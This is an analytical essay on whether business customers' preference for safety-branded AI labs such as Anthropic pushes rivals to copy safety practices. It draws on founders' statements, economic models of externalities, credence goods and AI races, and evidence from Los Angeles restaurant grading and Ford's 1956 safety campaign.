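# Whether customers who prefer safety-branded AI vendors push rivals to copy safety practices

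## The argument that customers can make AI labs compete on safety

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known, and all three sell their models to businesses and individuals. Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-branded vendor, a lab that presents its care about AI risk as a reason to trust it and buy from it. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. They left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety, according to Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI.

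Anthropic gives two reasons for building AI even though it considers the technology dangerous. The first is that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have careful labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet", as quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). The second is that a careful lab's success pressures rivals to match its safety practices, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Customers are one possible source of that pressure.

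### What the founders claim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) that customers can make AI labs compete on safety. His main example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic changed the pledge in 2026. Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation.

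*Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released in late 2024, explains the mechanism more fully. One co-founder argued that markets are pragmatic, so rivals copy whatever makes a company successful, and the more Anthropic's success depends on safety, the more safety they will copy. The group's shorthand for this was "export the seat belts". Amodei added that rivals will follow only if a lab shows that it can do well on safety "without sacrificing competitiveness", which a lab that doesn't compete can't show. This is hard even for Anthropic, and Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported Amodei's admission that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

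In that conversation, Amodei gave customers a modest role in creating this pull. He named the regulatory environment, then the kinds of people who want to work at different companies, and then, "even sometimes", the views of customers. A few minutes later, a colleague gave customers a larger role, reporting that Anthropic often hears on sales calls, "We're going with Claude because we know it's safer." At the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, Amodei described the RSP's spread without mentioning customers. He credited the example Anthropic had set and acknowledged that rivals do not always follow (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

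Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, makes the strongest version of the customer argument. In the interview published as WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025), Steven Levy asked her whether the Trump administration's retreat from safety had put the race to the top in jeopardy. She replied that no business had ever asked her for a less safe product, and that companies that have built their work around a model that seldom makes things up have little reason to switch to one that does so more often. In her view, Anthropic's products therefore set something like a minimum standard. Her second point was about employees who want to work somewhere careful. But she also said that the first thing businesses tell Anthropic is that its models are great, and that this is often why they choose it.

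Her answer seems significant because the question was about government. If regulators step back, the argument has to rely more on customers and employees than it did in Dario Amodei's original list.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Anthropic's founders mostly describe customers as wanting reliability. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the company's early business customers cared that the model behaved predictably and did not make up facts. But the founders say rivals have copied its Responsible Scaling Policy, its research into the inner workings of models, and its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for severe security risks. For the customer argument to work, customers' dislike of invented facts has to lead competitors to adopt measures such as a scaling policy.

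Buyer-protecting safety means practices that mainly benefit the customer, such as reducing a model's hallucinations (made-up facts) or promising by contract to keep the customer's data confidential. Catastrophic-risk practices aim to prevent very large harms to the public, for example by testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or by delaying a release until safeguards are ready.

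A bank that uses a model to summarize loan files gains directly from accurate summaries. If the lab also tests whether the model could help someone build a bioweapon, the bank benefits no more than everyone else, including the customers of labs that skipped the test. Economists call a benefit to people outside the sale an externality. The founders' comparisons with cars tend to obscure this difference. A crash test protects people riding in the car, usually the buyer or the buyer's family, whereas a bioweapon could harm people who never bought anything from an AI lab.

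In at least one case, the market did not reward Anthropic's caution. Dario Amodei told the CFR audience that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

Some practices serve both groups. Kahn reports that many business customers believe it is harder to make Claude break its rules, whether the aim is to extract bioweapon instructions, company secrets or hate speech. A retailer worried about an embarrassing chatbot and a government worried about terrorism can want the same defense. Dario Amodei calls such overlaps "synergies", and the customer argument is strongest where they are common. It is much weaker when a practice slows buyers down, raises their costs or makes the model refuse their requests without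 particularly benefiting them.

### How companies buy a model

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. A company can buy from Anthropic directly, either through staff subscriptions or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the company's own software send requests to the model. It can also get the same model through a cloud provider that may already hold its data, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, or buy another firm's product that has a model inside. Dario Amodei told Big Technology, for *The Making of Dario Amodei*, that most of Anthropic's revenue came through the API or through companies that put its models in their own products. The people who use those products may not have chosen Anthropic, or even know that they are using its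 models.

Many buyers use several vendors. Kahn found that the design software company Figma picked Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, but kept OpenAI and Google models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved parts of its office software to Claude because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. IBM combined Claude with other models in a programming tool, and its chief commercial officer, Rob Thomas, said building on Claude alone would probably have made the tool too expensive. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to treat Anthropic as one part of a portfolio and to resist long contracts.

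This way of buying partly supports the argument and partly weakens it. A company that already runs three models can shift work among them fairly cheaply, so the threat of lost business is credible. But it tends to choose task by task, weighing a lab's general reputation for caution against narrow questions such as how well its model handles COBOL, the old programming language that still runs much of banking. Distribution also affects which models companies use. Amazon has committed $8 billion to Anthropic and built Claude deeply into its cloud, which brings in customers whatever they think about safety.

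### Five links between a customer and a rival's conduct

Customers can change how a rival lab behaves only if five conditions hold in turn. Buyers must be able to tell which lab is safer, prefer that lab, and move their spending because of that preference. Rivals must then notice the loss and attribute it to safety, and they must respond by changing their practices rather than their publicity. As an illustration, if each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33).

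**Telling the labs apart.** Buyers can count a model's errors on their own documents, but a lab's caution about catastrophe is closer to what economists call a credence quality, which buyers cannot check even after using the product. Bloomberg Businessweek later reported that in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create bioweapons. Customers could not have learned of the warning, or judged how well Anthropic handled it, by using the model.

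Daniela Amodei is surely right that nobody asks for a less safe product, but that is weak evidence that buyers would choose a safer one that is slower, more expensive or more restrictive. Better evidence comes from Salesforce, although the customers involved wanted protection for themselves. One of the company's managers told Kahn that customers in finance and health care pushed it toward a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure.

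Anthropic's sales grew very quickly in 2025, but Kahn attributes this largely to Claude's performance on tasks that businesses care about, especially programming. Figma's head of AI products cited the quality of the code Claude writes. Anthropic's executives reply that reliability and safety are essentially inseparable. If so, no one can tell from sales figures whether customers were paying for reliability or safety.

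Anthropic's founders assume that rivals copy what makes the company successful. For this to spread safety practices, rivals must attribute the success to safety. A rival that credits Claude's programming ability will build a better programming model instead. By late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had narrowly beaten Claude on some software benchmarks, which looks like that kind of response.

**Changing practice.** A lab can publish a safety policy without changing much else. A similar policy at another lab also doesn't show that customers were the cause. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that shared regulatory pressure could produce the same convergence. Safety branding may even discourage other labs from copying a practice. One founder recalled in the Anthropic conversation that the company wanted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a third party, to design the scaling-policy concept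 because other labs would be less likely to adopt an idea that came from a single company.

A rival that expects to lose customers might improve before any of them leave, which would skip a step in the chain and leave no trace in spending records. The table lists what one would hope to observe, and each row needs to be checked separately for the two kinds of safety.

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
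|---|---|---|
| Buyers can tell which lab is safer | Buyers' rankings of labs agree with independent tests | Rankings follow advertising, or buyers cannot rank the labs |
| Buyers prefer the safer lab | Buyers accept a higher price or a weaker model to get more safety | Buyers drop safety once price or capability differs, or resist safeguards that slow their work |
| Buyers move money because of it | Spending shifts after a safety incident while prices and capabilities stay put | Spending follows new models and price cuts |
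| Rivals attribute the loss to safety | Rivals' filings, documents or sales staff name safety as a reason for lost contracts | Rivals answer lost contracts with discounts or better coding tools |
| Rivals respond with real practice | A rival pays for more testing, accepts outside checks or delays a release after losing customers | A rival publishes a policy and ignores it, or acts only once a law requires it |

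### Would it be enough?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (April 2025) that competition would leave a gap even if every link in the argument held. He accepts that it fixes some problems. When customers complained that OpenAI's model had become untrustworthy, the company's chief executive promised fixes on a Sunday. Once one lab finds a fix, others come under pressure to find one too. But pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. All the relevant developers have to adopt practices that are safe enough, and a race to the top has no mechanism for getting the last of them to do so. Adler calls this the adoption problem. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. His remedy is to pair the race with regulation that raises the minimum standard.

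A defender could reply that Anthropic never said the race would be enough, and Adler himself says he knows of no such claim. One founder called it a bet that could go wrong. Dario Amodei described the RSP to TIME as a step toward binding rules, and the company endorsed a California law that makes labs disclose how they guard against catastrophe.

As a defense of what Anthropic has said, this seems right. But it doesn't settle how much the customer argument is worth, which again depends on the kind of safety. A vendor whose model hallucinates mostly harms its own customers, who can leave, so it is tolerable if a few vendors lag. A single careless developer of a sufficiently capable model might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so for catastrophic risk the slowest adopter matters more than the average one. Anthropic appears to see the most burdensome measures this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in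 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of what it calls "Pacing the Frontier" is useless unless the whole industry takes part. If Anthropic expected customers to punish the labs that held out, it would have less reason to wait for them.

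## Economic models of when a rival copies a safer competitor

A company that loses customers to a better product has a reason to improve its own, but economists have described at least three ways this pressure can fail that could apply to AI safety. Customers may not bear the harm, may be unable to see the precautions, or may care too little about safety to be worth competing for. Models of the AI industry give mixed results, largely because they differ in whether they assume safety slows a lab down.

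### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $50 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm to the public, and the lab's own customers would have suffered 1 percent of that harm. Those customers would pay at most $5 million for the safeguard, although it is worth ten times its cost. They may well pay less, since each customer benefits whether or not it contributes.

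Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe this kind of externality as a typical market failure. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery, which harms the person depicted even though that person bought nothing. They add that a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, so caution can drive customers away as well as cost money. However, they note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence yet on how well these work over time.

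Courts could in principle correct the problem by making labs pay for the harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law can do this, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because developers, app builders and users share responsibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises a similar doubt about harms that arise when many AI agents interact. It also finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay ordinary damages, a common reason liability fails in other industries.

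One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, commented that a developer would never face liability if its system caused human extinction, but could earn trillions of dollars if its system automated the economy. The comment is not a survey result, but its logic seems hard to dispute.

Externalities can also be positive. Safety research has high upfront costs, and much of its benefit goes to other companies, which according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* creates the conditions for underinvestment. Rivals can copy a published safety technique cheaply, which helps it spread, but a lab that expects to be copied has less commercial reason to develop the technique. This disincentive may be weaker for Anthropic, whose founders say they want rivals to copy them.

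### Safety that customers cannot see

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain how products differ in what buyers can learn about them. Shoppers can judge clothes before paying and wine after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence qualities" for those that buyers can't judge even after use. Car repair is a standard example, because the owner gets back a working car without knowing whether the garage replaced a good part.

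A lab's precautions against catastrophe are hidden in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but that much of this information never becomes public.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that trade can stop entirely when buyers can't observe quality. In his example, used-car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so every sale would benefit both sides. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price falls, the better cars leave the market and the average drops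 again. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no trade takes place.

The market for AI models is unlikely to collapse so completely. There are only a few frontier labs, their names are well known, and customers come back every month. Reputation can therefore protect qualities that customers eventually notice, such as how often a model makes things up. It does less to protect precautions against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, since a careless lab and a careful one may have the same record for years.

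Akerlof also points out that when buyers judge a product by the average quality of its group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group rather than to the seller who provided it. If business customers see the leading AI models as about equally safe, a lab that spends more on safety improves its competitors' reputations along with its own.

### Customers who are not worth competing for

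A rival may earn more by not copying a safer competitor, even when customers value safety and can see it. In a classic 1982 model by the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton, companies first choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. If two companies sell identical products, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so they choose different qualities. One charges more and serves the customers who will pay most for quality, the other sells a cheaper product to everyone else, and both make money.

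For AI, this suggests that a careful lab's success could show its rivals which customers not to pursue. Banks and hospitals might buy from the safety-branded vendor, while a rival sells to start-ups and game studios that want low prices and few refusals. Shaked and Sutton's model assumes that every customer would choose the higher-quality product at the same price. But some AI customers dislike safeguards that block their work, which gives a rival even more reason to stay different.

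The differentiation argument assumes that a company can serve one group of customers without serving the other. A lab usually trains one main model and sells it to everyone, so a game studio also gets the training that makes the model more reliable for a bank. Other precautions, such as filters that a lab turns on only for some accounts, are easier to separate. The objection is therefore weaker for safety that is trained into the model than for precautions a lab can apply to individual accounts.

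### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how these problems interact. Suppose a rival lab earns $5 billion a year from business customers and risks losing 4 percent of it, or $200 million, to a safer lab. The rival can adopt the safer lab's practice for $100 million and keep all the revenue at risk. Or it can spend $10 million on a publicity label, such as a policy document that changes little inside the company, and keep 80 percent of that revenue by persuading enough customers to stay.

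| Response | Cost | Revenue recovered | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the real practice | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Adopt the label | $10 million | $160 million | $150 million |
| Adopt the label when an independent test exposes it | $10 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| Adopt a practice that delays a release | $600 million | $200 million | −$400 million |

The rival wants to respond to its customers, but the label is more profitable than the real practice. An independent test changes this by revealing which labs have adopted the practice, as crash-test ratings do for cars and hygiene grades do for restaurants. If the test cuts the label's recovery to 30 percent, the label nets only $50 million and the real practice becomes the better choice. The real practice is more profitable whenever the label's recovery is below 55 percent, so the test doesn't have to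 convince every customer.

The rival would not adopt the practice that costs $600 million in delay even if a test let customers verify it perfectly, because it would still lose $400 million. It would break even only if 12 percent of its revenue were at risk, three times as much as in the example. The rival's decision would be the same even if the delay would save the public billions of dollars, because it would receive none of those savings.

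The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. If that cost took half the revenue, the real practice would only break even, while the label would still net $20 million after the test. So verification is not enough when too little profit is at stake. The result could also reverse if adopting the practice made the two labs so alike that the rival had to cut its prices by 3 percent. The rival would then lose $150 million, more than it gained from the practice.

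### Tsoy's model: customers who pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied customers who have a direct financial reason to want a safer AI model. One AI lab, which Tsoy calls the provider, supplies a model to several companies that build it into competing products, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with travelers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the main version of Tsoy's analysis, the lab itself suffers no such harm. It benefits from safety only because agencies will pay more for access to a safer model.

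The players move in this order:

1. The lab decides how much data to collect for safety training.
2. Each agency negotiates an access fee with the lab.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each player anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backward from the last one. An agency's cost per unit sold, c, follows this formula:

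c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ

Here a is the part of the cost that more safety data can't remove, and b is the size of the accident cost that more data can reduce. N is the effective amount of safety data, and β determines how quickly accidents fall as N grows. If β is 1, doubling N halves the avoidable cost. The agency's own data, k, counts in full. The lab's data, n, is less relevant to any one agency, so Tsoy raises it to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the lab's examples do as much for an agency as about 100 of its own. But the lab's data helps all the agencies at once.

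Competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. An agency that reduces its accident costs earns more on each booking and can also take bookings from competitors, but the industry gains much less because those competitors lose the bookings. With five agencies, moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas imply that a cost reduction is worth about 2.3 times as much to one agency as to the industry. Each agency then aims for roughly 50 percent more safety data than a cartel would choose.

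The level of safety investment that maximizes industry profit is a low bar, because it is what the agencies would choose if they could agree not to compete, and it may be far below what the public would want. Tsoy also compares investment with the level that maximizes a broader measure, which adds consumers' gains from the products to industry profit. The agencies are sure to exceed that level only when competition is intense, and even this measure, in its main form, leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition does not always increase safety, because adding competitors reduces each agency's sales and profit, which leaves it with less to gain from preventing accidents.

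**The lab may invest too little.** The lab is well placed to pay for safety because one investment serves every agency. If there are enough agencies, it may invest so much that they do no safety training of their own. But the lab negotiates its fees after it has spent the money, and it gets only part of the value it has created. If it wins half of the gains in a negotiation over a flat subscription fee, and ρ is 0.5, the formulas imply that it collects about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. This result holds as long as the agencies still do some safety training themselves. If they have stopped, the lab may invest either less or more than would be best for the industry. The agencies would sometimes gain by jointly paying the lab to do more, but each one negotiates alone.

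The agencies also respond to a safer model by doing less safety work themselves. Until the lab's work alone provides more safety than an agency wants, each improvement by the lab replaces an equal amount of the agency's own work. The agency saves money, but the finished chatbot is no safer. A customer's willingness to pay for a safer model therefore doesn't prove that the public gets a safer product.

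In Tsoy's model, buyers' demand gives a lab a reason to invest in safety even when it isn't liable for accidents. This supports the customer argument for safety that protects buyers. But the main version of the model has only one lab, so there is no rival to copy its safety practices.

Tsoy sketches a version with several labs in an appendix. It assumes that switching between labs is somewhat difficult, because otherwise they would cut their prices until none made a profit. An agency can still threaten to use another lab's model, but this threat of lost business lowers the agency's fee without changing the level of safety. The simplest version assigns agencies to labs at random, so a safer lab can't win extra customers. The sketch therefore doesn't test whether rivals copy a lab that attracts customers through safety.

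Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably less common as training data grows. The cost formula nevertheless suggests that agencies would have no reason to pay for many catastrophic-risk practices. They invest because they bear b, the avoidable accident cost, and b is zero for a practice that prevents harm only to outsiders. A government could raise b by fining companies for accidents, and Tsoy finds that this increases investment in safety while reducing profits. Customers would then pressure the lab in response to the government's fines.

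Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful.

### Race models: when safety slows a lab down

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, make the opposite assumption. Pairs of developers race toward a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays an extra cost, while an unsafe one moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, which is close to the claim by Anthropic's founders that rivals copy whatever makes a company successful.

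In this model, imitation can spread unsafe practices as easily as safe ones. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe behavior does better and spreads when the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent. Between about 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but the unsafe ones tend to win and others copy them. Below 33 percent, risk-taking is better for the group as well in the model.

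These thresholds are very high because the prize is very large and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the public, caution would be better for society at much lower probabilities. The developers' incentives would stay the same, so they would act against the common interest over a wider range of probabilities.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers reward each other, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. A reward speeds up the developer that receives it and slows down the one that gives it, so it helps only if the speedup is larger than the slowdown. In one of their cases, a reward speeds up the receiver by 3 units and slows down the giver by 1.5, and the risk above which rewarding developers tend to displace unsafe ones falls from 78 percent to about 44 percent. But rewarding developers stay rare because they do worse than safe developers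 that accept rewards and give none. They mainly displace unsafe developers, and then the other safe developers take over. Punishment, in which safe developers slow down unsafe ones, works under a wider range of conditions, but it can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low.

This model doesn't include customers, but their money could act as a reward if it helped a safe developer move faster. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, customers would have to raise a safe developer's speed by about half to close the gap. Other safe developers would give up nothing to provide this reward, an advantage over the kind that Han and colleagues studied. Customers, rather than developers, would then be tempted to let others pay, at least for safety that benefits everyone.

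*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when a careful developer gets more resources. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts all the developers. In many versions of the model, better performance also makes a system harder to make safe. The size of this "safety tax" largely determines the results.

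In the model, an outside party can give one developer cheaper computing power. If that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the subsidy often increases the risk. The rival moves money from safety to performance to keep up, and the favored developer may not add enough safety of its own to make up for this. A very large subsidy reduces the risk, because the rival can barely compete and the favored developer has enough resources to be both ahead and safe.

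The result also depends on what "careful" means. In the main analysis, a careful developer is one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If one developer is much more careful than its rival, it is the better one to subsidize, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. This isn't generally true when every developer can cause one, which seems closer to the present industry, where several labs have powerful models in use at once. If "careful" instead means expecting to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidize the less careful developer. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computing many cases but did not prove them mathematically.

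Like this subsidy, customers who prefer a safety-branded vendor give a careful lab money that it can spend on performance as well as safety. The model therefore raises the possibility that Anthropic's commercial success makes its rivals less careful. But the analogy is incomplete, because nobody in the model chooses a product for its safety, so a rival that loses ground can recover only by improving performance. If customers also rewarded safety directly, the rival would lose some business by cutting corners.

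Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the safety tax could be small or even negative when a product has to be safe to count as good. Their example is the self-driving car, since few people would buy a powerful but unsafe one. This is probably the main difference between the race models and the view of Anthropic's founders, whose claim that reliability and safety are inseparable implies that the tax is low. That is plausible for reducing made-up facts, which makes a model more useful, but much less plausible for holding back a finished model for several months.

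Customers might also make AI safer without rivals copying safety practices. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, suggest that producers in a concentrated market might take more account of safety risks, since competition can push them to release products sooner and do less safety research. Customers could in theory concentrate the market by giving a careful lab a commanding lead, much as a very large subsidy does in Jensen and colleagues' model. But this would be the reverse of a race to the top, because it depends on rivals falling behind. It would also leave customers with fewer alternatives if the leading lab became careless, and Vipra and Korinek argue that regulators would then have to enforce safety standards.

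### When the models predict imitation

A profit-seeking rival copies a real safety practice when the profit it protects exceeds the full cost, including any delay and any loss from becoming more like its competitor. The practice also has to be more profitable than a label. Taken together, the models suggest that this is likely when:

- **Customers bear the harm.** They must lose money when the model fails, as Tsoy's travel agencies do, or the law must make them or the lab pay for harm to others.
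- **Buyers can distinguish the practice from a label.** They can learn this from their own use of the model if it concerns everyday reliability. For most catastrophic-risk practices, they would need published tests or outside inspections.
- **Enough profit is at stake.** The customers who would leave over safety must be worth more to the rival than the practice costs, and more than it could earn by concentrating on everyone else.
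- **The practice doesn't cost the rival its place in the race.** Either it improves the product, or customers reward it by enough to make up for lost speed.

Reducing made-up facts can meet all four conditions. A long delay to prevent public harm is likely to fail most of them, and independent testing would fix only the lack of visibility.

Many catastrophic-risk practices fall between these cases because they are fairly cheap. If the rival in the invented example could publish a credible test for dangerous capabilities for $5 million, it would break even if the test kept it from losing 0.1 percent of its revenue. A few large customers that insisted on the test could be enough, even if most buyers never read the results. Under these economic models, rivals are therefore more likely to copy inexpensive testing and disclosure than a decision to hold back a profitable AI model.

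## Evidence from restaurants and cars

Evidence from restaurants and cars helps test the models' prediction that rivals copy safety practices when customers can see and benefit from them. In both markets, buyers suddenly became able to compare safety, and researchers measured how sellers responded. In most of these cases, the safety measures protected the customer. Pedestrian protection is the closest parallel to practices aimed at catastrophic risk, because it protects people who did not buy the car.

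### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county government voted to make restaurants display the results of their hygiene inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but owners did not have to show customers the results. Under the new rule, restaurants that scored 90 or more received an A card for the window, those in the 80s a B, and those in the 70s a C. Restaurants below 70 received a card showing their numerical score.

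In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined the inspection records with sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. The rule came suddenly, which helped their study because restaurants had little time to prepare. The county's 88 incorporated cities also each decided when to make posting compulsory, so during 1998 some restaurants had to show their cards while others could choose.

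Before the hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did, as one would expect if customers couldn't observe hygiene. Once posting was compulsory, revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by 5.7 percent, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 percent at B-grade restaurants and fell by 1 percent at C-grade ones.

Inspection scores rose too, by 4.4 points out of 100 where posting the cards was compulsory and by about 3.3 points where it was voluntary. The raw average rose much more, from about 75 to about 90, but the county had also changed its scoring rules. Jin and Leslie estimate that one change in July 1997 added 8 points before any cards appeared. They also warn that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected posting to become compulsory, so the small gap between compulsory and voluntary posting may not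 be a sign that AI labs would disclose their practices without a law.

A higher score doesn't prove that a kitchen is cleaner. After the cards were introduced, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation to keep a restaurant from getting a B. They looked for real improvement in hospital records, and estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

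### The disputed health effect

The 20 percent figure became a standard argument for grading restaurants, and for simple public ratings in general. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that it does not hold up. They could reproduce it from the original years, 1995 to 1999. They then extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009, added laboratory reports of illness, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California just before the original data began. The main cause appears to have been contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its cards.

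Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak never reached. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grade cards in 1998, and found about the same "effect" there, although none of them had done so. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, salmonella cases fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with about 20 percent in Los Angeles.

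The original statistics had a second flaw. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as an extra comparison group, since clean kitchens should not affect them. The full calculation is:

Effect = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Outside Los Angeles, foodborne admissions were falling while other digestive admissions were rising, but their equation assumed that both followed a single trend. Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They found that foodborne admissions fell by about 17 percent in both places and that other digestive admissions rose by nearly equal amounts, so the estimated effect is close to zero. The original equation, applied to the same data, gives an apparent drop of about 24 percent.

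The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Using the whole state, the corrected equation still shows a drop of roughly 18 percent for the original years, but the drop is smaller and not statistically significant when campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, is counted as a foodborne illness. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title as the critique, maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties.

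That seems unlikely. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began four years before the grade cards. Any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually, but with this method it appears everywhere at once.

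Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that customers reward a visible grade and that restaurants get better grades in response. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is now weaker, because the hospital data had been an important reason to think inspectors weren't simply being generous. Some real improvement is still plausible, given how much money an A was worth.

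There is a little more evidence from other cities. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) describes a study that compared the city with the rest of the state and credited letter grades with a fall in infections. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested posting hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco. The scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning. But the Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

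A well-known brand only partly substitutes for a hygiene grade. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, since a dirty branch damages the whole brand. But franchised branches tended to make less effort and rely on the chain's reputation, and grade cards still improved hygiene significantly. A published safety rating might likewise add to whatever care AI labs already take to protect their reputations.

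### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Restaurants in Los Angeles had a public inspector to vouch for them, but Ford tried to sell safety without one. Its 1956 models came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that would collapse slowly in a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, the company set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety.

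Ford launched its safety campaign in September 1955. Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, pulled ahead in sales that winter, and in late January Ford's top managers ordered that advertising return to style and performance. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a museum's note on one of the advertisements, gives the conventional reading that the campaign did not increase sales and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell."

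Ronan disputes this. Ford's factory sales did fall by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Ford reported that 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding, compared with 25 percent who had ordered automatic transmission in its first year. Between 11 and 14 percent ordered seat belts, depending on which of Ford's figures one uses. This was far more than the company had expected, and its suppliers couldn't keep up.

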